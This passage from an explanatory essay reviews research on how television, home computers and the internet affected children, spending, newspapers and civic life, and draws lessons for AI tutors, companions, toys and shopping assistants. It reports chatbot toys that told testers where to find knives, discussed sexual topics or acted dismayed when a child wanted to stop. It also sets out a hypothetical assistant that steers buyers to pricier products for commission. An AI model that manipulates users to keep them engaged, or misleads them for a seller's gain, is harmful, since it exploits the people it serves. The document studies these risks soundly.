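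In California, Fairlie and Robinson (2013) gave free computers to a randomly chosen half of 1,123 pupils in grades 6 to 10 who had none at home. They report in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren* that those who received one used computers much more, but their grades, test scores and attendance did not change. Time spent on homework did not change either, which probably explains why grades did not fall as they did in Romania.

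The best-known early warning about home internet's effects on adults and teenagers came from the HomeNet trial. In *Internet Paradox*, Kraut and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. The finding was surprising because participants mainly used the internet to communicate.

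The trial gave every family a connection, so it had no comparison group, and participants chose how much to go online. Kraut and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a teenager who fell out with her friends halfway through might have gone online more because of it.

When Kraut and colleagues returned to 208 participants for *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), the negative effects had largely faded. In a new group of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, those who used the internet more generally had better social lives and well-being, although those with little social support fared worse. One likely reason for the change is that few of a new user's friends and relatives were online in 1995, but many were a few years later, so people could spend an evening e-mailing a sister instead of chatting with strangers.

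### Tutors that give answers

An AI tutor can affect learning in a way television could not, because it can do the child's work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer, and some with only their usual materials.

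| Compared with students without AI | Practice problems | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | No clear difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot seem to have used it to get answers, so they practised less than their marks suggested. A parent watching at home would have seen a child doing much better. The hints prevented the harm but did not produce a clear gain on the exam.

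AI tutoring can also help. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports on a randomised trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school students used an AI tutor in after-school sessions for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations. But the comparison group did not attend these sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons and the teachers.

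Both trials used GPT-4, and companies have since released far more capable models. These make fewer mistakes and may explain things more clearly, but they can also finish more of the homework. Better models alone will therefore not fix the problem in Turkey, which depends on whether students still do the thinking.

### Companions, toys and court cases

Evidence on AI companions, chatbots that people talk to for company, has the same problem as the early television surveys. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use a chatbot every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, but not how much they used the chatbot. People who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

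Fang and colleagues did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so their randomised trial does not show that chatbots cause loneliness. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot longer, just as unhappy Germans watched more television. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how they would have felt without one.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The benefit came partly from feeling heard, which a television cannot offer. In one experiment, people used the companion every day for a week, and it kept reducing their loneliness.

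A week is too short to show whether people start to see less of their friends. Even HomeNet's first results, which came after a year or more, were a poor guide to the next few years. How people feel after a week or a month with an AI companion is therefore weak evidence of how they will feel after years with one. The television evidence suggests asking what conversation with the companion replaces. Someone who would otherwise have watched a film alone may benefit, while someone who would have phoned a friend may be worse off.

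Young children may benefit from a device that replies. In *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement* (2022), Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from a person or a smart speaker, with or without questions along the way. The questions helped children understand the story, and the speaker's helped about as much as the person's. Such a device might have done more than television could for the children in Gentzkow and Shapiro's study whom nobody read to. But if it replaces a bedtime story that a tired parent would otherwise have read, the child may understand the story equally well and still lose time with a parent.

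AI toys bring other risks. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested toys with built-in chatbots. Some told testers where to find matches or knives, and some discussed sexual topics in detail. The tests didn't measure how often toys say such things in ordinary play, or how hearing them affects children.

Several American states sued in 2026 over harm that chatbots had allegedly done to children. Courts may accept some of the allegations and reject others. Even proof that a chatbot harmed one child would not show whether children who use chatbots do worse on average.

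Averages can also hide serious harm. Suppose a chatbot badly harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users would have about a 90 percent chance of including nobody who was harmed, and a finding that the average user was fine could be accurate. Among ten million users, the chatbot would badly harm about a thousand. Court cases and incident reports can reveal such harm long before a trial does, so the lack of an average effect is no reason to dismiss them.

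The television evidence on time also applies to talking toys, since children aren't reading while they play with one. It is much less useful for predicting how long children will want to keep talking to them. Some of the toys that U.S. PIRG tested acted dismayed when the user said it was time to leave, which a television set in 1955 could not do.

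## Advertising, household spending and media jobs

Whether a company gains from keeping a child talking to a toy depends partly on how it earns its money. If parents pay once, a longer conversation brings in nothing more and adds to the company's computing costs. If they pay monthly, a child who keeps asking for the toy helps keep the subscription going. If the toy carries advertising, every extra minute can bring in money.

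American television stations in the 1950s made their money by selling viewers' attention to advertisers, so families could watch for free once they had bought a set. This way of funding television affected which programmes people saw, what they bought, and who could make a living from newspapers and theatre.

### Selling viewers to advertisers

In *The media and advertising*, Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005) describe commercial television as a *two-sided market*, in which a company brings together two groups that affect each other. Advertisers want more viewers, but most viewers want fewer advertisements. The station needs both groups, though only the advertisers pay it.

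Anderson and Gabszewicz explain an early model by the economist Steiner that shows how this can affect programmes. Suppose 67 of every 100 households will watch only game shows and the other 33 will watch only sport. If two competing channels both show game shows, each gets 33.5 households. Switching to sport would get a channel only 33, so neither switches, and a third of households have nothing they will watch. If three channels all showed game shows, each would get only about 22 households, so one would do better with sport. A single company that owned two channels would also show sport on one of them, because a second game show would only split its own audience.

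That last result depends on sports fans refusing to watch anything else. If they would rather watch a game show than nothing, a company with no competitors can show one game show and keep everybody. Competing channels then have more reason to offer variety. So competition doesn't always make programmes alike, but the model explains why a few channels funded by advertising may all compete for the same large audience.

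Advertising also gives a station little reason to care how much people enjoy a programme, provided they watch it. Anderson and Gabszewicz put the price of a 30-second prime-time commercial at about 2 cents per household, so twenty commercials in an hour bring in 40 cents per household, however much the family enjoys the programme. If 33 sports fans would pay $2 each for a match, a subscription channel could earn $66 from them, while a free channel would earn $13.20 from the same 33. Subscriptions can therefore make minority tastes worth serving, although Anderson and Gabszewicz warn that higher prices tend to benefit broadcasters at viewers' expense.

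Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues (2023), in *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets*, found that American television channels whose viewers watch a lot of television charge advertisers less for each viewing of a commercial. Suppose an advertiser wants everyone to see a commercial once. A retired man who watches three channels will see it even if the advertiser drops one of them, so none of the three can charge much for him. A student who watches only one channel can be reached only there, so that channel can charge the full value of reaching her. This helps explain why advertisers pay more for young and male audiences, who watch less, even though older people tend to have more to spend.

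### Did television make people spend more?

*Television and American consumerism* (Kim, 2022) uses the licence freeze to compare retail sales in counties with and without television. Sales grew by 3 to 4 percent more in counties with it, and cars accounted for a third of the difference. Television advertising raised sales growth only for durable goods, which people keep for years. Kim thinks this supports the view of many historians that television encouraged Americans to buy things for social status, since neighbours are more likely to notice a new car than a new brand of soap.

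Status is only one possible reason. The largest advertiser on network television in early 1954 was Procter & Gamble, which sells soap and other household basics. Its commercials may have worked well without raising total soap sales, because people who switch brands do not wash more often. Some of the extra spending on durable goods may also have been on television sets, which cost about $300 and were of little use without a signal.

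The extra sales in counties with television may include spending that shifted from other counties, which would not raise the national total. Suppose two counties each have $100 million in retail sales. Television reaches one of them, and its dealers start advertising cars. If residents of the other county then spend $1 million there that they would have spent at home, sales are $101 million in the county with television and $99 million in the other. Comparing the counties gives a difference of $2 million, although their combined spending has not changed. Researchers can check for this by leaving out counties next to those with a station.

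People may also have bought sooner instead of buying more. A family that replaces its car in 1951 instead of 1953 raises sales during the freeze and lowers them afterwards. Durable goods are the easiest purchases to bring forward, especially on credit. Baker and George (2011), in *The Role of Television in Household Debt*, found that families with early access to television were more likely to borrow for household goods and owed more on durables. Their total non-mortgage debt was not clearly higher. They may have borrowed less for other things, or they may have worked more to pay for some of their purchases. Baker and George found suggestive evidence that they worked more, which would mean that some of the spending was new. This is compatible with television's effect on retirement, since young families could have worked more while some older people stopped.

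Kim also found that local highway construction and birth rates rose when television arrived, which makes the sales result harder to interpret. Kim sees this as consistent with historians' accounts of how situation comedies spread the ideal of suburban family life. But highway departments plan roads years ahead, and people in a county with new roads and more babies will probably buy more cars whatever they watch. Some of the counties with television may have been growing faster than the others. The 3 to 4 percent increase is therefore good evidence that sales and television rose together during the freeze, but somewhat weaker evidence that commercials caused the whole increase.

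### Western commercials in East Germany

East Germany provides a clearer test of how commercials affect people's choices. Most East Germans could receive West German television, but about a tenth, notably around Dresden, lived too far from the border or behind hills and couldn't receive it. Because East Germans couldn't buy the advertised products, advertisers weren't targeting them and had not picked the areas where demand was likely to be highest. The products came on sale after reunification in 1990.

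Bursztyn and Cantoni (2014), in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, compared what people then bought. Those who had been able to watch Western television did not clearly spend more in total, but they divided their spending differently. For each additional minute of commercials a day that West German television had given a category of goods during the 1980s, they spent 1.5 percent more on that category, relative to other categories, than people in the areas without a signal. The difference remained when Bursztyn and Cantoni looked only at places near the edge of the signal and when they accounted for distance from West Germany, but it had disappeared by 1998.

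The East German study measures the effect of having watched Western channels earlier than others, which faded within eight years. Everyone in the former East could receive those channels by 1990, so the comparison would miss any rise in spending that commercials caused among all East Germans. Together with the American evidence, the study suggests that advertising changes what people buy more reliably than how much they spend.

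### What newspapers lost

Newspapers also sold readers' attention to advertisers, and television competed for both. In the 2021 version of their paper, Angelucci and colleagues estimate that television's arrival had these effects on local newspapers:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Copies sold | −3.1% |
| Subscription price | −3.3% |
| Price of advertising space | −2.0% |
| National advertising in evening papers | −3.9% |
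| Local advertising | No clear change |
| All stories | −6.6% |
| Original local stories | −10.1% |
| National stories from news agencies | No clear change |

Evening newspapers, which competed with television for the same hours, accounted for most of the loss in readers. When Angelucci and colleagues include all newspapers, not just those in cities that got television close to the freeze, they estimate that copies sold fell by 2.3 percent.

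These declines in readers and advertising are small. National advertising made up only about a tenth of the advertising space a typical evening newspaper sold, so losing 3.9 percent of it reduced the paper's total advertising space by less than half a percent. Local shops kept advertising in the paper because stations carried hardly any local advertising at the time.

The loss of local news is larger and harder to explain. Television offered very little local news, so one might expect newspapers that faced competition in national news to put more effort into local stories. Angelucci and colleagues counted stories in 102 newspapers on four days of each year from 1946 to 1955. An average issue had about 61 original local stories, so a 10 percent drop means about six fewer.

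Their explanation is that newspapers sold local and national news as a bundle. Suppose one reader would pay 4 cents for local news and 2 cents for national news, and another would pay 2 cents for local and 4 for national. A paper with both can charge each reader 6 cents and earn 12. A paper with only national news could earn no more than 4 cents, either by charging one reader 4 or both readers 2, so adding local news brings in another 8. Now suppose television gives national news away and neither reader will pay for it. The paper can then earn at most 4 cents, all from local news. If local reporting costs 5 cents for every two readers, adding it was profitable before television but loses money afterwards, even though both readers value it as much as before.

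People who never bought a television could therefore still lose local news. Angelucci and colleagues also found that voters became less likely to split their votes between parties, particularly when they chose a president and a House member on the same day.

### A few stars and fewer performers

Before television, a successful entertainer typically played to a few hundred people at a time. A local station could reach far more, and in its early years it had to film most shows live near its own transmitter. Dozens of cities therefore needed performers at once. Koenig used census records from 722 local labour markets to see what happened to the pay of actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers:

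| Place in the national pay ranking | Local entertainers at that level after a station opened |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | About twice as many |
| Next 4% | Perhaps half as many again, but possibly no change |
| Between the 25th and 90th percentiles | Fewer |
| Bottom quarter | More |

The total number of entertainer jobs fell by about 13 percent in places that received a television signal, although the margin of error means the fall could be anywhere from about 1 percent to more than 20 percent. There were on average 49 entertainers per 100,000 people before and after the boom, so a 13 percent fall would mean about six jobs lost in a city of 100,000.

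Pay at the top rose because one performer could now serve an audience that had once needed many. The economist Rosen set out this "superstar" theory in 1981. It requires that people prefer one excellent act to several ordinary ones. Koenig told the American Economic Association for *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023) that listening to two mediocre comedians is not nearly as rewarding as one good show. The same technology should not create stars where two average workers can replace one very good one.

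Television's early stars were mostly people who were already doing well. About 60 percent of the stars of 1950 whom Koenig traced had been in the top tenth of earners in 1940. Videotape arrived in 1956 and let stations show programmes recorded elsewhere, which left much less work for local stars. Korla Pandit, an organist, had been a favourite on a local station in Los Angeles, but by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at the openings of shopping malls. Across the country, local stations no longer affected top pay by 1970.

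A forecaster in 1953 who predicted from the same evidence that every city would have its own television stars would have been right about the technology of the day but wrong within a few years. AI-generated music and stories could change who earns the money again. If listeners still want particular people, those people may reach an even larger audience while the rest lose work, as happened with television. If listeners are happy with whatever an assistant composes, the income may go to the company that runs it rather than to performers. Television offers no precedent for that, because channels still had to hire people to appear on them.

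### The internet took the small advertisements too

Like television, the internet hurt newspapers by competing for their advertisers, but a forecaster who expected losses like those of the 1950s would have badly underestimated the damage. Early television had room for a limited number of commercials, which suited a national soap company better than someone selling a used bicycle. Websites could publish unlimited small advertisements and let people search them.

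In 1955 the *Decatur Daily*, an evening paper in Alabama, sold about 537,000 lines of national advertising, 758,000 lines of classified advertisements and 3.7 million lines of advertising to local businesses. Television competed for the national advertising, the smallest of the three. Angelucci and colleagues describe how classified advertisements later moved to sites such as Craigslist, while social networks supplied community news free. Newspapers therefore lost much more of the bundle that had paid for local reporting than they had lost to television. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to ask which advertisers the new medium could serve as well as how many readers it would attract.

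The internet also changed which people were hardest to reach. Young people watch less television than older people but use social media more. Advertisers pay extra to reach the young on television. On Facebook, Gentzkow and colleagues found, they pay most to reach the oldest users, who use social media least. Both patterns fit the explanation that advertisers pay more for people who see fewer of their advertisements. A simple preference for young customers cannot explain both, although the test is imperfect because older and younger users also differ in what they buy.

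Targeting weakens the reason to show everyone the same thing. In Steiner's example, two channels ignored the 33 sports fans because each channel could show only one programme at a time. A website can show sport to those 33 and game shows to everyone else, with different advertisements for each group. People with minority tastes are better served, but the company has to find out who likes what. Subscriptions reduce the need to attract advertisers, although a company can charge users and sell advertising too, as newspapers have long done.

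### What connected devices add

Unlike a 1950s television, a smart television can identify what is on its screen and send a record of it to the manufacturer. In 2017 Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission and the state of New Jersey that it had collected viewing records from 11 million televisions without their owners' consent. In December 2025 Texas sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL, making similar allegations.

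Such records make viewers' attention more valuable to advertisers. An advertiser that knows the retired man has already seen its commercial can show him something else instead of paying to repeat it. Heavy viewers, whose attention television companies could sell only at a low price, may then become worth more. A manufacturer that expects to earn money from viewing records and advertising also has a reason to charge less for the set. The buyer pays less at first but later gives up some privacy, often without knowing how much.

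Amazon makes smart speakers and also runs a shop, so it can profit when a family reorders cereal by voice. Suppose a company loses $20 on each speaker and earns 5 percent on what people buy through the device. It recovers the loss once a household has spent $400. The household doesn't have to spend more overall, because Amazon earns just as much when a family buys its usual cereal there instead of at the supermarket. If people only play music and set timers, though, the company earns nothing to offset the $20 and has to charge a fee, add advertising or try harder to interest them in shopping.

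Television's history suggests that companies earning money from advertising or sales will probably design household devices to hold people's attention or bring them to the shop. Families' purchases will probably shift towards what the devices promote, though their total spending may change much less. Researchers should look first at large purchases that people can make earlier than planned, especially if an AI assistant also arranges credit.

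Advertisers may pay more to reach a household when they have fewer other ways to reach it. A family that watches several channels and shops in several places is not worth much to any one of them. If it replaces most of these with one assistant, the company behind that assistant could charge sellers a great deal for access. The families who rely on an assistant most would then also be the most profitable to influence.

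### An assistant paid by the seller

A television commercial could make someone want a kettle, but she still had to go to a shop, where she could see other kettles and their prices. An AI assistant can choose the kettle and order it for her. If sellers pay the company that runs the assistant, the company's interests may conflict with hers when the assistant chooses.

Suppose 1,000 households want a kettle and two models are equally good. One costs $40 and earns the AI assistant's company a $1 commission, while the other costs $50 and earns it $6. A commercial for the $50 kettle might persuade 50 households to buy it, who would overpay by $500 in total. If 600 households accept whatever the assistant suggests, recommending the $50 kettle costs them an extra $6,000 and earns the company an extra $3,000. Each household loses only $10 and will probably never find out.

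The company may decide against this because customers who do find out could leave. How much that matters depends on what else it earns from them. If a household makes 20 such purchases a year, a free assistant earns $20 in commissions by recommending the cheaper products and $120 by recommending the more expensive ones. The company could lose up to 83 percent of its users and still earn more by misleading the rest. If users also pay a subscription of $240 a year, the totals rise to $260 and $360, and misleading them is more profitable only if fewer than about 28 percent leave. A subscription gives the company a much stronger reason to be honest, but it doesn't remove the temptation, particularly if few people compare prices.

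Commissions don't have to lead to bad advice. If every seller pays the same percentage and the assistant ranks products by quality and price, a commission may pay for a useful service. Even then, the assistant may leave out a seller who pays nothing, and a buyer who has never heard of that seller's product won't notice that it is missing.

The television studies can't show how often any of this will happen, because they measure what people chose for themselves after seeing commercials, not what an assistant chose for them. Researchers could test this more directly by changing the commissions at random and checking whether the assistant's recommendations change, but they would need the company's cooperation. Without it, they could give assistants from several companies the same shopping list and compare each one's purchases with the best offers a careful person can find.

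## Effects that arrive a generation later

A researcher could find out within weeks whether an assistant recommends overpriced kettles, but would need decades to find out whether children who grow up with assistants vote less, or trust their neighbours less, as adults. Most television studies measured changes within a few years of the first broadcast, so they could easily have missed such effects.

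### Ageing, events and generations

Suppose a survey finds that Americans belong to fewer clubs than they did twenty years ago, and that young people belong to the fewest. Putnam (1995), in *Tuning In, Tuning Out*, distinguishes three possible reasons for such differences:

- *Life-cycle effects* occur because people change as they age. Everyone's close-up eyesight gets worse, but national demand for reading glasses hardly changes, because young people with good eyes keep replacing old people who die.
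- *Period effects* occur when events change people of all ages at about the same time. Between 1965 and 1975, trust in government fell sharply among young and old Americans alike.
- *Generational effects* occur because people who grew up at different times differ for life. Society can then change without any individual changing, as older generations die and younger ones grow up. This process is called *cohort replacement*.

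Surveys alone cannot separate these effects, because a person's age is simply the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Take an invented survey of how many clubs people belong to:

| Average number of clubs | Aged 30 | Aged 50 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1990 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Two explanations fit all six numbers exactly. One is that people keep the habits of their youth, and each generation belongs to 0.4 fewer clubs than the one born 20 years earlier. The other is that generations don't differ, and people belong to 0.4 more clubs with every 20 years of age, but events between 1970 and 1990 reduced everyone's memberships by 0.4. People born in 1940, for example, belonged to 1.6 clubs at both 30 and 50, either because they never changed or because the effects of ageing and events cancelled out. Any mixture of the two explanations fits equally well,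 and surveying more people would not show which is right.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If events caused the decline and those events stopped in 1990, average membership would stop falling at once. If the decline was generational, membership would keep falling for decades as older generations, who joined more, died, even if people born after 1960 were no less inclined to join than those born that year.

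To choose between them, a researcher has to add an assumption, such as that people between 30 and 70 don't join more clubs as they age. Putnam acknowledges that this kind of analysis has "more unknowns than equations" and that researchers must also rely on history and common sense. Researchers can also use a natural experiment. Two people of the same age, surveyed in the same year, belong to the same generation, so if only one of them grew up with a television signal, neither age, events nor date of birth can explain a difference between them.

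### What a study in year 10 would find

Imagine a device that enters every home in year 0 and affects only people born afterwards. Adults are between 18 and 78, with equal numbers at every age. Nobody affected reaches adulthood before year 18. From then on, one-sixtieth of the adult population is replaced each year, so the affected share in year *t* is (t − 18) ÷ 60. Suppose affected adults belong to one club and everyone else belongs to two:

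| Year | Adults born after the device arrived | Average number of clubs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 18 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 28 | 17% | 1.83 |
| 48 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 63 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 78 | 100% | 1.00 |

A study of adults in year 10 would correctly find no effect, however many people it surveyed, because everyone affected is still under 10. Concluding that the device was harmless would be a mistake, since the effect eventually halves club membership. Researchers could test the children's reading or ask how often they play with friends, but they could not yet find out whether the children will join a union.

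Comparing all adults in places that got the device early with those in places that got it late would show little of the effect. If one county got the device four years before another, the affected share of adults would differ by at most 4/60, or about 7 percentage points, and average membership by at most about 0.07 clubs. But a researcher who compared only people born during those four years would find the full difference of one club.

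Real generations differ in size. By Putnam's count, Americans born after 1946 grew from 24 percent of adults in 1974 to 60 percent in 1994. The formula gives lower figures, 17 and 50 percent, mainly because it ignores the baby boom.

### Putnam's case against television

Putnam studies *social capital*, meaning the networks, norms and trust that help people act together. He found that the share of Americans who attended a meeting on town or school affairs fell by 39 percent between 1973 and 1993. Time diaries suggest that time spent on clubs and organisations fell by about half between 1965 and 1985. Educated people join more groups, so rising education should have pushed membership up. In *Civic Disengagement in Contemporary America*, Putnam estimated that overall social capital had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s.

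Several obvious explanations did not fit. Americans were moving house slightly less often than in the 1950s, and people who worked longer hours belonged to more groups, not fewer. The decline was much the same in cities and small towns, and among rich and poor. But people born at different times differed a great deal, even after Putnam adjusted for education:

| | Born in the early 1920s | Born in the late 1960s |
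|---|---|---|
| Group memberships per person | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Trust other people | 50–60% | 25% |
| Vote | About 75% | 40–45% |
| Read a newspaper daily | 70–80% | 25–30% |

Putnam followed the same generations from 1972 to 1994 and found almost no sign that they joined more groups as they got older. He concluded that most of the decline was generational, and suspected television because the most active generations were the last to grow up without it. Adults who read newspapers more than average and watched television less belonged to 76 percent more groups than those who did the opposite. Putnam estimated that increased viewing might directly account for a quarter to a half of the loss of social capital, but he said the evidence was not yet strong enough to prove that television was to blame.

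The generational interpretation assumes that the effects of ageing and of events did not offset each other. In the invented survey, people born in 1940 belonged to no more clubs at 50 than at 30, but ageing may have pushed their membership up while events pushed it down. Putnam prefers the simpler, generational explanation, which may well be right, but following people as they age cannot prove it.

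The dates also fit less well than Putnam suggests. The decline he describes starts with people born in the early 1930s. Someone born in 1932 turned 18 in 1950, when only about one home in ten had a television, so growing up with television cannot explain why the decline began. It could have made the decline worse among people born later.

Putnam's comparison of readers and viewers has a different weakness, which is that it covers what adults were watching at the time, not what they had watched as children. It may also reflect self-selection since, as Putnam acknowledges, people who think badly of others may prefer to stay in and watch television.

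### Replies from Norris and Uslaner

Norris's *Does Television Erode Social Capital?* (1996) cites comparative research that found no uniform decline in turnout or confidence in government across advanced democracies. All of these countries had television, so the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the device itself drives people out of public life. Norris and other communication researchers also objected to treating television as a single experience regardless of what people watch, and the Norwegian and Canadian turnout studies have since supported that objection.

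Putnam later accepted part of this criticism. According to Durante and colleagues, he wrote in his 2000 book that news and educational programmes probably encourage people to take part in public life, while light entertainment probably discourages them.

The political scientist Uslaner questioned the timing. The Wilson Quarterly's *Whom Do You Trust?* reports that the share of Americans who thought most people could be trusted fell from 58 percent in 1960 to 36 percent in 1998, although viewing had levelled off. This mismatch is a strong objection if trust depends on how much adults watch now, but a much weaker one if the effect is generational. The imaginary device above entered every home in year 0 and never changed, yet average membership kept falling until year 78.

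Uslaner also separates trust from club membership. People who trust strangers tend to volunteer and give money, but they don't necessarily join bowling leagues. So a fall in membership isn't by itself evidence that people trust each other less.

In 1995 Putnam predicted that Americans would join groups, trust one another and vote even less by 2010, unless something gave civic life a dramatic boost. The prediction did poorly on voting, since a larger share of eligible Americans voted for president in 2008 than in 1992. Generational change may have had less effect on turnout than he thought, or exciting elections may have outweighed it. His exception for a dramatic boost makes it hard to tell which.

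### Television and village groups in Indonesia

Putnam's evidence that television causes people to withdraw came mainly from one study, of Notel and its neighbouring towns. For *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), Olken surveyed about 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Mountains there block television signals to some villages but not to others nearby. People in the surveyed villages could receive five channels on average.

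With each additional channel, people spent 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, split about equally between them. Places with good television reception usually have good radio reception too, so Olken could not separate the effects of the two. Each additional channel also came with:

- about 7 percent fewer social groups in the village
- 11 percent lower attendance at group meetings, according to hamlet leaders
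- a fall of 3.6 percentage points in the share of people who said that people in general could be trusted, which averaged 25 percent.

An 11 percent fall in attendance is only about one fewer meeting per adult every three months. Over the same period, 14 extra minutes of viewing and listening a day add up to 21 hours, so most of that time must have come from activities other than meetings. Visits to friends' homes did not increase, and if anything became less frequent.

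Villages with good reception might always have had fewer groups, so Olken also used national surveys from before and after private channels began broadcasting in 1993. This second comparison also linked television to lower participation, with each additional channel reducing the chance that a person took part in any social organisation by 2.4 percentage points.

The youngest adults in the Java survey were about eight when private television began, and most were much older. Olken found no significant difference between the responses of older and younger people. This supports Putnam's claim that television reduces participation, but suggests that it can do so within ten years, by changing people who are already adults. If growing up with private channels has a further effect, it was too early to see it in 2003.

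Putnam had also argued that places with less social capital tend to have worse government. The villages in the survey were building roads with public money, so Olken sent observers to the planning meetings and had engineers dig samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Attendance fell by about 3 percent with each additional channel, but just as many people spoke, and the amount of missing money did not increase. People may have stayed away from meetings where they had little influence anyway.

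### Italian children and pensioners

Durante and colleagues studied an effect that lasted long enough for one generation to replace another. Private television was illegal in Italy until 1976, when it became legal for local stations only. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi launched a network in 1980 by having local stations show the same programmes at the same time. His company, later called Mediaset, reached about half the population by 1985 and 98 percent by the end of 1990.

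In the mid-1980s about 90 percent of Mediaset's airtime was light entertainment and films, while the state broadcaster gave more than half of its airtime to news and education. Mediaset had no news programmes until 1991. Berlusconi did not found his party, Forza Italia, until December 1993, so the early channels were not campaigning for it.

Durante and colleagues obtained the location and power of all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset was using in 1985. They used engineering software to calculate the signal in each town and the signal it would have had without hills in the way. They compared towns within small areas, where a hill may shield one town from a transmitter but not a neighbouring town at the same distance. Signal strength was unrelated to how towns had voted between 1976 and 1992. Towns with better signals were slightly richer and better educated, so they adjusted for both.

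These are the effects of a signal one standard deviation stronger on Forza Italia's share of the vote, in percentage points, from Durante and colleagues:

| Election | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1994 | +0.9 |
| 1996 | +0.7 |
| 2001 | +0.8 |
| 2006 | +0.9 |
| 2008 | +1.0 |
| 2013 | No clear effect |

The 1994 result was almost the same in towns with fewer than 10,000 people, which a broadcaster would have had little reason to target. Towns that Mediaset reached before 1985 had its game shows and soap operas for only about three years longer, on average, than towns it reached later. The extra years evidently made a difference that was still measurable in 2008.

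In 2013 the towns with better early signals instead gave about half a point more to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by a former comedian. It leaned left, but like Forza Italia it attacked professional politicians. Surveys show a similar pattern. Early viewers were more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, but no more likely to want restrictions on abortion. Durante suggested in the AEA's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) that television had made people more receptive to the simple language such parties use.

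The age of the viewers mattered a great deal:

| Age in 1985 | Chance of voting for Forza Italia | What else differed later |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | +7.8 points | 15 points less likely to be interested in politics, 10 points less likely to belong to an association |
| 10 to 54 | No clear effect | Little |
| 55 or over | +9.8 points | 17 points more likely to get their news from Mediaset |

Older viewers seem to have become attached to the channels and then watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. Children seem to have grown up less interested in public life. In a 2012 test, those who had been under 10 at the time also scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy, though that figure may be too high because the sample was small. Military records of 1.36 million men who had been between 7 and 12 in 1985 show a loss of less than 0.05 points on a seven-point intelligence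 scale.

The effect lasted partly because people who had been under 10 in 1985 joined the electorate as the pensioners died, so the two groups together remained about a fifth of voters. Even the oldest of these children had barely reached voting age in 1994. A researcher who studied only that year's election would probably have found the effect among pensioners and predicted that it would fade as they died.

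A researcher studying the children in 1987 could perhaps have found that they were reading less, but nobody could have predicted which party would benefit, because neither Forza Italia nor the Five Star Movement existed yet. The effects of a childhood habit may depend on events that happen after the children have grown up.

### The first children with home internet and assistants

Just over half of American adults used the internet in 2001, so most people who have had it at home since infancy are in their mid-twenties or younger. Researchers can already study how these young people vote, but need to choose a comparison group carefully, because today's 60-year-olds differ from them in age as well as upbringing, and people who were 25 in 1990 lived through different events.

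The German villages that were too far from a telephone exchange for early broadband offer a better comparison. A child who was five in 2005 is now 26. Researchers could check whether people who grew up just beyond the distance limit vote more, or join more clubs, than those who grew up just within it. They would need to know where people lived as children, since many will have moved. The children in California who received free computers at random are also adults now, and researchers could ask them the same questions. Most of these people probably had smartphones by the end of their teens. Both comparisons would therefore measure only a few years' difference in access, though the Italian results suggest that a few years can be enough to have an effect.

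Nobody yet knows how growing up with a conversational assistant affects people as adults, including the manufacturers and worried columnists who make claims about it. A child born in 2014, the year of the first Echo voice assistant, is now about 12 and cannot vote for president until 2032. Children born since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are four at most.

Researchers can still measure things that might matter later, such as how much children read and whether they join teams. They could also give assistants to some families at random and follow the children for twenty years. But it would be hard to keep the other families without assistants for that long, especially when the phones they already own may receive one in an update.

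### Devices that change faster than children grow up

Some people would object that it makes little sense to look for a generation raised on AI assistants. They would argue that the assistant a child uses at four may have almost nothing in common with the one she uses at ten, in which case no generation will grow up with one stable technology.

But television was not very stable either. Families went from one shared set to several, and according to Putnam, the average household with a television watched over 50 percent more in 1995 than in the 1950s. Still, a child of 1955 and a child of 1985 could both fill an evening with entertainment at home. For a generational effect, only the feature that causes it has to last, even if everything else changes. With assistants, that feature might be a child's ability to get an answer at any time without asking a person.

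The objection is stronger for effects that come from one particular version. Suppose a company sells an assistant for four years, and the children born in those years grow up to join half as many clubs as other people. They would never make up more than 4/60 of adults, so national membership would fall by only about 3 percent, and hardly anyone would notice. The next version might also have the opposite effect. National trends would therefore reveal little, and researchers would have to compare people born only a few years apart.

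Results would also arrive too late to help parents choose a toy, because the manufacturer would have stopped selling it years before a study showed what it had done to its first users. The findings could still help those users, and might show which features to avoid in later toys.

Even that requires knowing what the device was like. Durante and colleagues reconstructed Mediaset's programmes from the television listings in an Italian newspaper for the first week of every month from 1983 to 1987. Newspapers don't publish what an assistant says to a four-year-old. Unless companies keep their old models and record when each one reached people's homes, a researcher in 2050 may find plenty of adults who grew up with assistants but be unable to find out what those assistants told them.

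## How past forecasts about the home turned out

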